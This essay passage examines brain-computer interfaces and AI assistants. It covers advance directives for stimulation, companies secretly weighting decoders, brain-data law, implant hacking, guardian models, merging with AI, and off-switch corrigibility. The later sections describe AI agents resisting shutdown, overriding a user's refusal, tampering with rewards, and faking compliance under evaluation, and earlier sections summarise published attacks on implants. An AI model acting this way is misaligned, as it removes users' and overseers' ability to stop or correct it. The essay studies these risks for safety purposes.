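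Agreement doesn't settle every hard case either. Leentjens's patient chose the stimulation with a clear mind, and his manic self would probably have agreed. The cautious rule would then permit his mania, though his doctors accepted it only after a thorough ethical evaluation. It's also unclear what "doing nothing" means when a patient's stimulator has been running for three years and turning it off would leave him bedridden.

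### Instructions for a future self

If no version of a person should always take priority, the person could at least decide beforehand which version should do so in particular situations. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger.

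An instruction of this kind has more authority than an ordinary preference because Alice expected to change her mind and planned for it. It especially suits stimulation, where doctors know in advance that a setting may affect judgment. A user can also give such an instruction to approve a change. The man who wanted to quit smoking might ask for an implant that reduced his craving, and if it worked, he would have chosen his lack of interest in cigarettes.

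On the other hand, Alice may have written it in a panic about a test result that turned out to be wrong. She also couldn't know what her future self would be like. If the assistant can never accept a change of mind, she has lost a freedom that anyone who buys their own lunch still has. For a burger, it is probably enough for the assistant to remind her of what she wrote and then let her have it.

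A mood-altering implant should have stricter rules. Before the operation, the patient could agree on a range of settings he may freely adjust the current within. If he later wanted to go above that range, his doctors would ask him about it at two settings, on different days, and go ahead only if he gave the same answer both times. He could also name a relative who may request a check, since the two patients with unnoticed hypomania would not have reported it themselves. The agreement should expire after about a year unless he renews it, so that it doesn't bind him indefinitely if he has changed as a person.

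This approach wouldn't work for every patient. Lowering the stimulation wouldn't have helped the patient whose mania outlasted it, and a deeply depressed patient may refuse at the low setting because she is ill. She would need to say beforehand whether a refusal in that state should count. But the approach would have been a better answer to Synofzik's patient than turning him down. He could have tried a slightly higher voltage for two weeks, with a relative watching him, and then gone back to 3 volts before deciding whether he still wanted to be a little happier.

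## Who else can turn the interface against its user?

The drift described so far was unintended, but a company, an employer or a hacker may gain from an interface that serves them instead of its user. The company is in the best position to make that happen because it already controls the software.

### What the maker controls after the operation

After surgeons implant the electrodes, the device's maker can usually still update the decoder, decide where the recordings go, choose which suggestions appear first and which language model writes them, and stop supporting the device. A user who dislikes an update can't switch devices as easily as someone replacing a phone, because switching might require another operation.

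Suppose a man asks his assistant to order from a café, and two cafés nearby have similar names. The neural evidence is 0.6 for the one he means and 0.4 for the other. If both have the same prior, the order goes to the right café. If the other café pays the company to double its prior, its score rises to 0.8 against 0.6, and it gets the order. The man can't tell this from a decoding error, and if he complains, the company can truthfully reply that decoders make mistakes.

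There is no public evidence that any BCI company has done this. An auditor could look for it by rerunning stored neural scores with neutral priors, or by checking which option the errors favour. If the two cafés are equally popular and each name is equally likely to be mistaken for the other, about half of 100 mix-ups should favour each café. An 80 to 20 split would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

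The choice of language model creates a similar conflict. Grok, which drafts replies for one Neuralink volunteer, comes from another of Elon Musk's companies. The volunteer may just like Grok, but a company with a stake in both products has a reason to make its own chatbot the default, and people change defaults less often when every click takes effort.

In the United States, the FDA reviews significant software changes to medical implants and can approve a plan for future AI updates in advance. It checks whether an update is safe and effective, but an update can meet both standards and still favour the company's partners.

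### Who gets the recordings?

Consumer headsets get less scrutiny than implants. Pauzauskie (2024) counted at least 30 unregulated devices on the market, mostly headsets and headbands, that collect EEG or similar data of medical quality.

In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a report for the Neurorights Foundation published the same year, Jared Genser, Stephen Damianos and Rafael Yuste reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. All but one of the companies appeared to have access to their users' brain data with no meaningful limits. Nearly two thirds could share data with third parties in some circumstances. The review covered what companies allowed themselves to do, which may be more than they did. The foundation also campaigns for laws on the subject. The findings don't carry over to implant trials, where ethics boards review the consent forms.

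Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator in Chile, challenged such a policy in court. He had bought an EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv and chosen the free licence. According to The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), he couldn't access his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. Emotiv kept the recordings in its cloud, even after a user deleted an account, and its policy let it share them for purposes he had never specifically approved.

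Recordings can also reach people the user never dealt with. dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) describes a UN report warning that brain signals from a gaming headset could one day be used as evidence against its wearer.

### When the company stops answering

A company can also harm its users by ceasing to support their implants. Second Sight, a Californian firm, made a retinal implant called the Argus II that gave blind people crude vision through a camera mounted on glasses. More than 350 people received one of its retinal implants. The company stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, as Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. When a Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, broke his external processor, Second Sight couldn't help, and he had to find a replacement through his own contacts.

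Autonomic Technologies, which made an implant for cluster headaches, closed in 2019 and left more than 700 patients without support. One of them, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, could keep his implant working because he is an electrical engineer. The woman who described her seizure-warning implant as part of herself lost it after its maker collapsed.

These companies ran out of money, and none acted out of malice, so a duty to be loyal to users would have done little by itself. It would help more to require a company to deposit its software, technical specifications and a maintenance fund with an independent body before the first operation. That would make trials more expensive, and some small companies might not start one. Without it, though, patients carry a financial risk that they are badly placed to judge.

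### Break-ins

A hacker could also turn an interface against its user, but would have to break in, whereas the manufacturer can use an ordinary update. Researchers have shown that breaking into some devices would be fairly easy. In 2008, Daniel Halperin and colleagues used radio equipment in a laboratory to read patient data from a heart defibrillator and change its settings. In 2018, a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium found that a widely used neurostimulator neither encrypted nor authenticated its wireless messages, so it had no way to distinguish a doctor's instructions from a stranger's.

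Attacks can also target what a headset reads. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed 28 volunteers images related to private facts, such as where they banked, while a consumer EEG headset recorded their reactions. The recordings reduced the uncertainty about those facts by roughly 15 to 40 percent compared with guessing. In 2021 Chinese researchers added noise too faint to notice to stored EEG recordings and made spelling software choose letters they had picked. They didn't test the attack on anyone who was using the software to communicate.

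Other scenarios are still conjecture. Nobody seems to have documented a malicious attack on a patient's brain implant, or shown that an intruder could steer a person's decisions through one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry about tampered chips, since a future device may combine parts from many suppliers, but they don't report an actual case. The password phrase for inner speech wouldn't help against any of these attacks, because it controls when the decoder speaks, not who can access the device.

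### A guardian inside the interface

Bhattacharjee, Nita Farahany and colleagues want to build protection for users into the software, in addition to the external protection that audits and encryption provide. They borrow from the law on fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who must put another person's interests first because they hold power that this person can't easily check.

They give three reasons why BCI users can't check how software reads their signals. The reading is a probability, which the user can't confirm. The system may act within milliseconds, before he can step in. It may also draw on activity he isn't aware of, such as preparation for a movement. The first reason is overstated for speech, since Casey Harrell can see immediately that a word is wrong. It applies better to assistance, where a user who sees four drafts knows whether he likes them but not why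 he got those four.

Privacy law doesn't solve this, in their view, because it mainly controls who sees data and does little about subtle nudges. They propose three duties:

- Loyalty means not putting profit or third parties ahead of the user's welfare, and telling the user about anything that might compromise the system's service to him.
- Care means competent design, testing and monitoring, and active support for the user's ability to make informed decisions.
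- Confidentiality means exposing as little revealing brain data as possible, and sharing it only with informed consent.

Two models would put these duties into practice. A base model decodes the signals and proposes an action. A separate guardian model compares each proposed action or data transfer with written rules, then allows, blocks or redirects it. The idea resembles Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI checks outputs against written principles.

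Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would help train the guardian by rewarding or penalising its decisions in simulated cases. It could also learn by observing how human fiduciaries handle sensitive information. Testers would then try to trick it, and monitoring software would check whether its standards weaken over time.

Their main example is a robotic arm that can detect preparation for a movement before the user is aware of it. The guardian would let this preparatory activity make the arm more responsive, but not start a movement. Nancy Smith's piano could have worked the same way. The system would also check periodically that its early readings matched what the user went on to do, and recalibrate if they didn't.

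### Would the guardian work?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues present a design but no working system, so for now it can only be evaluated by argument. An obvious worry is that the company would hire the experts, train the guardian and install it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that developers set the limits within which such safeguards operate, that financial pressure can change those limits, and that a model may learn to look compliant during evaluation and behave differently afterwards.

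They propose outside checks. Independent boards would review the system, users could sue over breaches of duty, companies could adopt legal forms that let them weigh users' interests against profit, and separate trusts could hold the recordings. These checks would help, but none directly stops a company from changing the guardian overnight. A better safeguard would be to require an independent body to approve every update to the guardian. Otherwise, the company could delete the rule against selling the café a higher prior and make the sale the next day.

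Another problem with expert training is that doctors who went by a patient's best interests might teach the guardian to block every order for cigarettes. The user should be able to change the rules about his own life, and the experts should mainly write the rules that restrain the company.

Speed is a harder problem than the proposal acknowledges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that BCIs act too fast for users to intervene and note that implants have limited computing power, but they don't explain how a guardian would keep up. Harrell's decoder estimates speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, or about 430,000 times in a 9.5-hour day. A guardian that needed half a second for each estimate would fall behind immediately. One that kept up but wrongly blocked one estimate in a thousand would interrupt him about 430 times a day.

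The guardian could instead review only actions with consequences, such as purchases, messages and data transfers. With 100 of those a day, the same error rate would mean one wrong block every ten days. But the guardian would also need to see the neural scores and the priors, because the finished café order alone would give it no reason to block the purchase. For stimulation, where software may have to react immediately, a fixed limit, such as a daily maximum number of bursts, is probably better than a second AI.

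The duties can also conflict. Suppose a man has had two seizures and tells his assistant not to mention them to his doctor. Loyalty and confidentiality favour silence, while care favours telling the doctor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't rank the duties. In one place they write of "placing user welfare above all else", which suggests telling the doctor, and in another of a duty to "advance the user's self-determination above all else", which suggests keeping quiet. Human doctors face such conflicts too, but they have professional rules, case law and colleagues to consult. A guardian would need a rule written beforehand, preferably one the user had seen. For instance, the guardian could keep the secret unless someone else was in danger, and keep reminding the man of the risk.

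#### A guardian that knows best

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognize that the guardian could become paternalistic. In their example, a user decides that the benefits of sharing his brain data outweigh the risks, but the guardian classifies the recipient as untrustworthy. Refusing to share the data would take away a decision that is his to make. They recommend soft paternalism, an idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which the guardian warns the user or suggests a less invasive option but doesn't forbid anything. They also want users to be able to overrule the guardian.

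A second proposal, dynamic consent, is riskier. The system would pause when it detected confusion or pressure, explain the choice more clearly, and proceed once the user showed real understanding. But someone would have to decide which recordings count as confused, as with a decoder for approval. Mistaken pauses would also be a heavy burden for some people. A man who types nine characters a minute would need almost seven minutes to show that he understands in a 60-character reply. If the system paused often, it could silence him more effectively than the company it was meant to protect him from.

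One warning and a one-click override would be enough for most choices. But brain stimulation can alter the judgment a user needs to decide whether to override, so the user and their doctors should agree on its limits in advance.

### What the law protects in late 2026

A guardian would be voluntary unless the law required it or gave users rights they could enforce. Most current laws protect brain data, and fewer cover what a device does to its user.

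| Law or text | Status in December 2026 | Protects data? | Limits what the device does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | In force since 2021 | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Privacy laws in California, Colorado, Montana and Connecticut | In force | Yes | Hardly |
| Delaware's privacy law | Starts in January 2027 | Yes | Hardly |
| Vermont's privacy law | Starts in January 2028 | Yes | Hardly |
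| Vermont's neurological rights act | In force since May 2026 | Yes | Yes, but without definitions or penalties |
| Federal MIND Act | Proposed | Orders a study | Not directly |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Adopted in November 2025, not binding | Yes | Yes |

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require the law to protect brain activity and information derived from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, when it ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The Transmitter calls it the first ruling of its kind against a consumer neurotechnology company. The amendment could support a case about manipulation, but Girardi's case was about who kept his recordings.

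#### The American states

The state laws mostly add neural data to the categories that privacy law already treats as sensitive. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) summarises the first four. In California, users can ask a company to show, correct or delete their neural data, and can stop it from selling or sharing the data. Connecticut requires consent before a company processes neural data.

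The wording of the laws leaves gaps. Colorado's definition covers biological data that a company uses or intends to use for identification, so a company that used EEG only to guess someone's mood could argue that the definition doesn't apply. Montana was the first state to define "mental augmentation", which includes direct manipulation of neural activity, but its law only extends existing protections for genetic data to neural data. The law may not even cover many neurotechnology companies because, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* points out, it kept, perhaps by accident, a definition written for genetic testing firms.

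California's definition of neural data also excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. An assistant's record of which drafts its user accepts would therefore probably not count, although it might reveal more about how to influence him than signals from his motor cortex do. Delaware's law goes further. It requires people to opt in and treats an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to reveal a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*.

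Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices* reports that even the Neurorights Foundation's medical director accepts that these laws protect the data but not the algorithm or AI that uses it. The café could therefore buy its higher prior without anyone selling brain recordings.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) comes closest to covering the use of an interface against its user. It recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". It also recognises a right to change a decision about neurotechnology, which could matter to someone who regrets an implant or wants to keep one.

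But the act sets no penalties and defines none of its terms. A company might argue that a user authorised a change by accepting an update. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that the bill originally defined both "brain-computer interface" and "conscious bypass", which roughly meant using technology to influence someone's brain without their awareness. The final version dropped both definitions and asked an advisory council to propose definitions by 15 January 2027.

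California has also restricted employers. HR Dive reports that Assembly Bill 1883 stops them from using AI tools to monitor a worker's emotional state or collect neural data, but lets them use surveillance tools for safety. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026) confirmed in October that limits on collecting workers' neural data had become law.

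#### Federal and international rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which might include a suggestion that someone secretly paid for. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, adds that the FTC has to work case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices, which is the FDA's job.

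The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in 2025, would direct the FTC to study how to protect neural data and prevent exploitation. Parts of the bill also cover related data, such as eye movements or voice patterns that could reveal a person's emotions, according to Inside Privacy. Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* says federal agencies could no longer buy neurotechnology that conflicted with the FTC's findings. That could influence what companies build, but the bill wouldn't forbid a device from manipulating its user.

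UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It covers data, but also calls for tighter rules on products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, and advises against non-therapeutic use in children.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI from subliminal manipulation and workplace emotion recognition, as the Spanish government site Futuros notes. The Act's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of manipulation. However, the ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. It might cover an assistant that drove someone into debt, but wouldn't cover one that ordered from the wrong café.

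### Do these rules burden useful devices?

Blackrock Neurotech, whose electrodes many BCI trials have used, objects that lawmakers are writing rules for hypothetical uses in an already heavily regulated field. LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam* quotes Blackrock's leaders as saying that differing state laws could confine companies to certain states or to academic research. Bhattacharjee and colleagues share part of this concern. They think treating all neural data as equally sensitive could hold back research for little benefit, because some low-resolution EEG reveals little more about a person than data the law already covers.

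The objection is weaker for implants than for headsets. Vermont's privacy law applies to companies that process neural data from as few as 3,000 consumers, with no minimum revenue, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). That could cover a small headset company. But far fewer than 3,000 people worldwide use implanted BCIs, and the law exempts much of the health-care system.

By contrast, Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that the laws cover too little, because companies can infer so much about mental activity from other data. The Neurorights Foundation opposes adding such inferences to neural-data bills, partly because the first four states all rejected the idea and industry would fight it. Leaving them out may help a bill pass, but it also leaves users exposed to an assistant that learns their weaknesses from their clicks.

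A rule based on how companies use data could answer both complaints. José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief for Girardi, argues for this approach in The Transmitter, partly because it would not burden basic research. In the café example, the rule would forbid paid weighting whether the company relied on brain recordings or past orders, but it would still allow ordinary calibration. It would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can more easily find out whether a company stores recordings than how it weighted a name. Companies would therefore have to keep the neural scores and priors behind consequential actions for a limited time, in a form the user could show an inspector and later delete.

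## Would linking AI to a brain make it share that person's goals?

Laws and guardian models restrain an interface whose aims differ from its user's. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others hope to remove that difference by merging people with AI. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the merger as the moment when human and artificial intelligence "become one", and presents Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant, as an early example. But Arbaugh uses his implant to move a cursor, and an AI on his laptop is no more likely to share his goals than if he used a mouse.

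A closer link to a person's brain would tell an AI more about what that person wants, but the AI would still need a reason to use that knowledge for the person's benefit, just as reading his victims' minds wouldn't make a con man more honest.

### The case for merging

Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". He expected people to build AI more capable than themselves. He argued that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it, so people and AI should be on one team. Musk's version of the merge is the AI layer that would feel like part of its user.

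A particular division of labour between the brain and the AI might stop the AI from having other goals, though a feeling of unity wouldn't. niplav describes designs in which a human brain replaces the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning. If a woman ran a charity this way, she would decide what it should achieve over ten years, and the AI would only work out the next few steps, such as booking vans. The AI would be much less able to pursue a ten-year plan against her, because making such plans would be her job. A fast link would help her keep up with the AI's steps and stop bad reasoning as it happened.

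BCIs might also make people better at overseeing AI. niplav imagines someone who can hold 11 items in mind instead of 7, or send a colleague a complicated idea without explaining it. But the people building more powerful AI could use the same devices, so safety researchers wouldn't necessarily gain on them.

### Why a link may not be enough

niplav's main objection is that merging may be nothing more than faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can probably give an AI any instruction or rating that they could give it through a BCI. Suppose the charity's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and the woman can review 100 of them by keyboard or 200 through an implant. The implant raises her share from 1 to 2 percent. When a new model makes 20,000 decisions a day, she is back to 1 percent.

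She would also slow the system down. A rival charity that let its AI plan alone could respond to a flood at three in the morning, while hers would have to wait for her to wake up. Donors might well prefer the rival, and she would be under pressure to hand the planning over to the AI, even though the arrangement was safe because she did the planning herself.

Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will merge with machines. In 2001, according to a survey quoted in the discussion under niplav's essay, he thought that linking brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that he has since become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing an interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery.

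A link that can stimulate the brain is more dangerous than one that only reads it. According to niplav, people have had a lot of practice resisting manipulation through words, but the brain didn't evolve to withstand hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. Nobody has shown that an AI could take control of a person this way. Still, Leentjens's Parkinson's patient became manic from a current that no AI controlled, so a system that chose its signals to change someone's judgment might not need very precise access.

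An AI with different goals would also have a reason to remove any person who could interfere with those goals. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, concludes that the idea "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can. People don't need the link to make an already aligned AGI safe, and linking to an unaligned one could be a serious mistake.

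This seems to me the most damaging reply to merging as a general solution.

It leaves out the case of an AI that already aims to help but doesn't know enough about what the person wants. Better data could make that AI more useful.

### A modest, read-only device

Most of these replies concern very powerful AI and apply less to a personal interface that only reads brain activity and uses a modest language model. Without stimulation, the software can't act on the brain directly, though it can still influence the user through what it shows on the screen. A model that only completes sentences has little opportunity to remove the user.

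For a man who types nine characters a minute, the speed argument even favours the device, because faster interaction may determine whether he takes part in a conversation at all. An AI that could talk faster without him would not replace him, because the purpose is for him to say what he means.

Shulman's reply still applies in a weaker form. An assistant trained on accepted drafts would only use better brain data to get more drafts accepted, so its developers have to give it a better goal first.

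### Brain recordings as training data

In 2021, the philosopher Robert Long described three ways to use brain data for AI alignment, drawing mostly on conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. All three require only reading data from the brain.

The first is imitation. Language models learn to reproduce what people write, and Long suggests training them to reproduce some of the accompanying brain activity as well. A model might then produce its sentences in a more human way. But human thinking includes spite and self-deception, so imitating it more closely wouldn't necessarily make a model kinder.

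Long's second proposal is to use brain recordings as a richer approval signal. A person judging an AI's answer usually gives a yes or no, or a score. A brain recording might separately show that they found the answer funny, slightly disgusting and not very convincing. Few people could report their reactions on a dozen such scales at once. The grounding problem applies to each of these scales. Long leaves open whether brain data would work better than a simple rating from 1 to 10.

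The third is value learning, in which an AI infers what people care about. Many sets of values can explain the same behaviour, and brain data might rule some of them out. Long says little about how brain data would do this, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain represents values.

Hubinger asked how much useful information a person with a BCI would produce in half an hour, compared with someone typing. For information about approval, a rough estimate can be made from the Tufts University blood-flow decoder, which distinguished good robot performance from bad about 77 percent of the time. If both are equally common, each reading carries about 0.22 bits, so it takes four or five independent readings to match one reliable click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. At one reading every six seconds, half an hour would yield about 66 bits, as much as 66 clicks would provide. That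 is worth having if the user is busy with something else.

#### The 2023 workshop

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours listing ways in which neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* groups their ideas into six approaches:

- extracting human knowledge and values from brain recordings
- enhancing people's abilities
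- studying how people form values, so that AI can form them similarly
- "cyborgism", or interleaving human and AI thinking
- emulating whole brains
- using brain activity as a reward signal for AI

Participants ranked the approaches they thought likely to help most as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. They expected cyborgism, the closest of the six to merging with AI, to be slow and difficult too, but without helping much. These were quick judgments by a small group, and the organisers ranked cost themselves because nobody chose to join that discussion.

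The participants' main worry was that the hardware would arrive after AGI. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 10,000 neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain would take 23 doublings, or about 170 years. A comment under the workshop's write-up gives 2104 as the date, but that doesn't follow from the comment's own figures. The same comment estimates that the Utah array, a common electrode implant, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records.

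Since then, researchers have tested the reward signal most directly. They trained simulated robots on error responses and blood flow, though the labels didn't capture anyone's values. Another comment under the write-up proposes comparing people's fear or disgust signals with ratings generated by an AI, a common and cheap substitute for human feedback. Existing EEG headsets might be good enough for this. The test should also include ordinary human ratings, because a brain signal that did better than the AI's ratings could still be worse than asking people.

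### Merge Labs and Conduit

Merge Labs, the best-funded new attempt at a merger, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity. Another co-founder, Sumner Norman, apparently helped organise the 2023 workshop.

Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes Merge Labs' plan to add proteins to neurons, probably by gene therapy, to make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head. Most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a form doctors could use, and the founders expect the work to take many years. In September, Butterfly Network (2026) announced it would license its ultrasound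 chips to Merge Labs.

Ultrasound might reach the deep regions involved in emotion, which could give Long his richer approval signal. But Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder, says ultrasound could also change brain activity. A device that both read approval and changed brain activity could raise its score by changing what the user approves of.

Merge Labs' backers don't explain how a link would change an AI's goals. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI calls BCIs a more direct way to express intent, and expects AI to "interpret intent, adapt to individuals" and work with limited and noisy signals. That describes ordinary assistance. Co-founder Alex Blania talks about creativity and understanding. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports an expectation in Silicon Valley that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment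 their brains to take advantage of AI. People who feel compelled to use a device will find it hard to reject its terms.

A start-up called Conduit is working on a read-only version by training models to turn brain recordings made from outside the head into text. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that AI will become a "natural, joyful extension of you", and imagines a morning at work in 2027. She glances at some plots, and every ten seconds the software sends its best guess at her thoughts to an AI agent, which starts work on them. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and the agent decides to update a chart for it.

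She presents this as an optimistic scenario, and it would save her a lot of typing. But she didn't ask for the chart. The agent acted on a passing thought, so its usefulness depends on how well it predicts what she would have asked for.

### When better prediction means fewer questions

In *assistance games*, a mathematical framework for designing helpful AI, the AI's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it doesn't fully know and must learn from the person's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to work out when an AI would let a person stop it. In the game, the AI can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off.

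Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to accept an invitation for its user. Accepting is worth +10 if he wants to go and −10 if he doesn't, and the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that he wants to go. Accepting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the assistant asks him first, and he gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, the average is 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 10 = 6.5, so it asks before accepting.

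Now suppose that a better personal model raises the probability to 99 percent. Accepting at once is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.4, so the assistant stops asking. In general, if p is the probability that he wants to go and a is the share of questions he answers correctly, the averages are:

accepting at once: 10 × (2p − 1)

asking first: 10 × (p + a − 1)

Accepting immediately is better whenever p is greater than a, so the assistant stops asking when it is more confident in its own prediction than in his answer.

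Sometimes an AI should act without deferring to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, a user who errs 5 percent of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 43 percent of the time when they are 1 and 0.3 percent when they are 20. The AI would then decide trivial matters itself and keep asking the user about important ones.

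A noisy BCI disrupts this arrangement because decoding errors don't become rarer when the question is important. The EEG decoder in the simulated kitchen was right only 59 percent of the time. If a user could answer only through that decoder, the assistant would stop asking once it was more than 59 percent sure, even if the user never made a mistake. It would stop asking people with the weakest signals soonest.

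Brain data can also let the assistant avoid asking the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about what they want. If there were another source, the AI might have a reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A BCI that reads signs of approval could be such a source.

#### If the model is confidently wrong

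Switching to acting without asking is harmless if the 99 percent figure is accurate. Out of 100 invitations, the assistant would accept 99 that the user wanted and one that he didn't. If it had asked, he would have had to answer 100 questions and would have missed about five evenings he wanted through his own mistakes.

But suppose the model's probability that he wants each invitation is 99 percent, when he wants only 60 of the 100. The assistant accepts 40 invitations he doesn't want. If it had asked him first, it would have accepted about two of those. Without asking, the average value falls from 5.5 to 2, while the assistant's estimate of it is still 9.8.

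Asking him occasionally might not fix the problem. If an assistant is 99 percent sure he wants to go, and allows for a 5 percent error rate in his answers, it would still be 84 percent sure after he said no, and would treat his refusal as a probable mistake. It would take a second, independent refusal to bring the figure down to 22 percent.

### Keeping the assistant unsure

An obvious remedy is to stop the assistant from becoming so confident. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) tested this idea with software that uses people's choices to learn their preferences, such as how much butter they like in a risotto. They confirmed that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. They also point out that choices reveal the order of someone's preferences but not their exact strength, so some uncertainty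 should remain however many choices the software has seen.

An assistant made as unsure as possible would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the assistant had more options. Developers should therefore check its confidence against what users say. To show at the usual 95 percent confidence level that the assistant is right at least 99 percent of the time, they would need about 300 correct predictions in a row.

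An AI can measure its uncertainty about a user's values well and still leave one of them out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the AI's model of what people might want can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the assistant is unsure how much its user cares about food, company and cost, but its model leaves out his promise to keep Fridays free for his daughter. If every weighting of these that it considers favours the Friday dinner, it can explain his "no" only as a mistake. Carey therefore wants obedience to depend on something simpler than the whole model being right, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

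### A veto without a price

A veto could be that simpler thing, provided the assistant can't weigh it against other benefits. If the assistant loses 50 points for ignoring "stop", it will ignore the command whenever it expects to gain more than 50 by doing so, and a larger penalty only raises that threshold.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a general version of this problem for agents that can either switch themselves off and receive no further reward, or tamper with their reward and receive more than twice the normal maximum from then on. No single reward function can guarantee that such an agent, when maximising its total reward, will meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction. The paper proposes keeping several separate rewards and ranking them, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. The safety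 rewards come first, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety.

Another approach, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls indifference, adjusts the reward so that the AI gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. The AI would then have no reason to resist the veto, but it would also have no reason to keep the veto working.

The assistant also shouldn't decide whether a BCI user has said "stop". If the personal model interprets the signal, it can classify it as probably unintended. A separate detector for a jaw clench or an eye movement would be safer for users who can make either movement. The detector in the simulated kitchen recognised 96 percent of clenches, so if misses were independent, it would miss both clenches of a user who clenched twice about once in 600 attempts. A false alarm would only pause the assistant.

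A user's veto shouldn't always turn off an implant that stimulates the brain. Turning off the stimulation left Leentjens's patient unable to leave his bed. The veto could instead return the device to a setting that the user and his doctors agreed on beforehand.

### What may it do without asking?

A veto helps only if the user notices in time what is happening. In Bashkansky's imagined morning, the software sends a guess every ten seconds, or 2,880 in an eight-hour day. If 1 percent of those guesses started a task she didn't want, she would have about 29 tasks to find and cancel.

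The simplest protection is to limit what those tasks can do. The agent could redraw a chart in a separate copy of her file without asking, since she can delete the copy. It would need a deliberate request before it sent a message, spent money or changed anything she couldn't easily restore. These limits don't depend on the personal model's estimate, so they would hold even if the model assigned 99 percent probability to a wrong guess.

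These limits would be somewhat inconvenient for her, and she might reasonably want to loosen them. She could let the agent book trains after it had proposed the right one many times, while still requiring it to ask before accepting invitations. The agent shouldn't loosen the limits itself, however good its record. Even after fifty correct train bookings in a row, its error rate could be almost 6 percent, and those bookings would be very little evidence of whether it knew whom she wanted to have dinner with.
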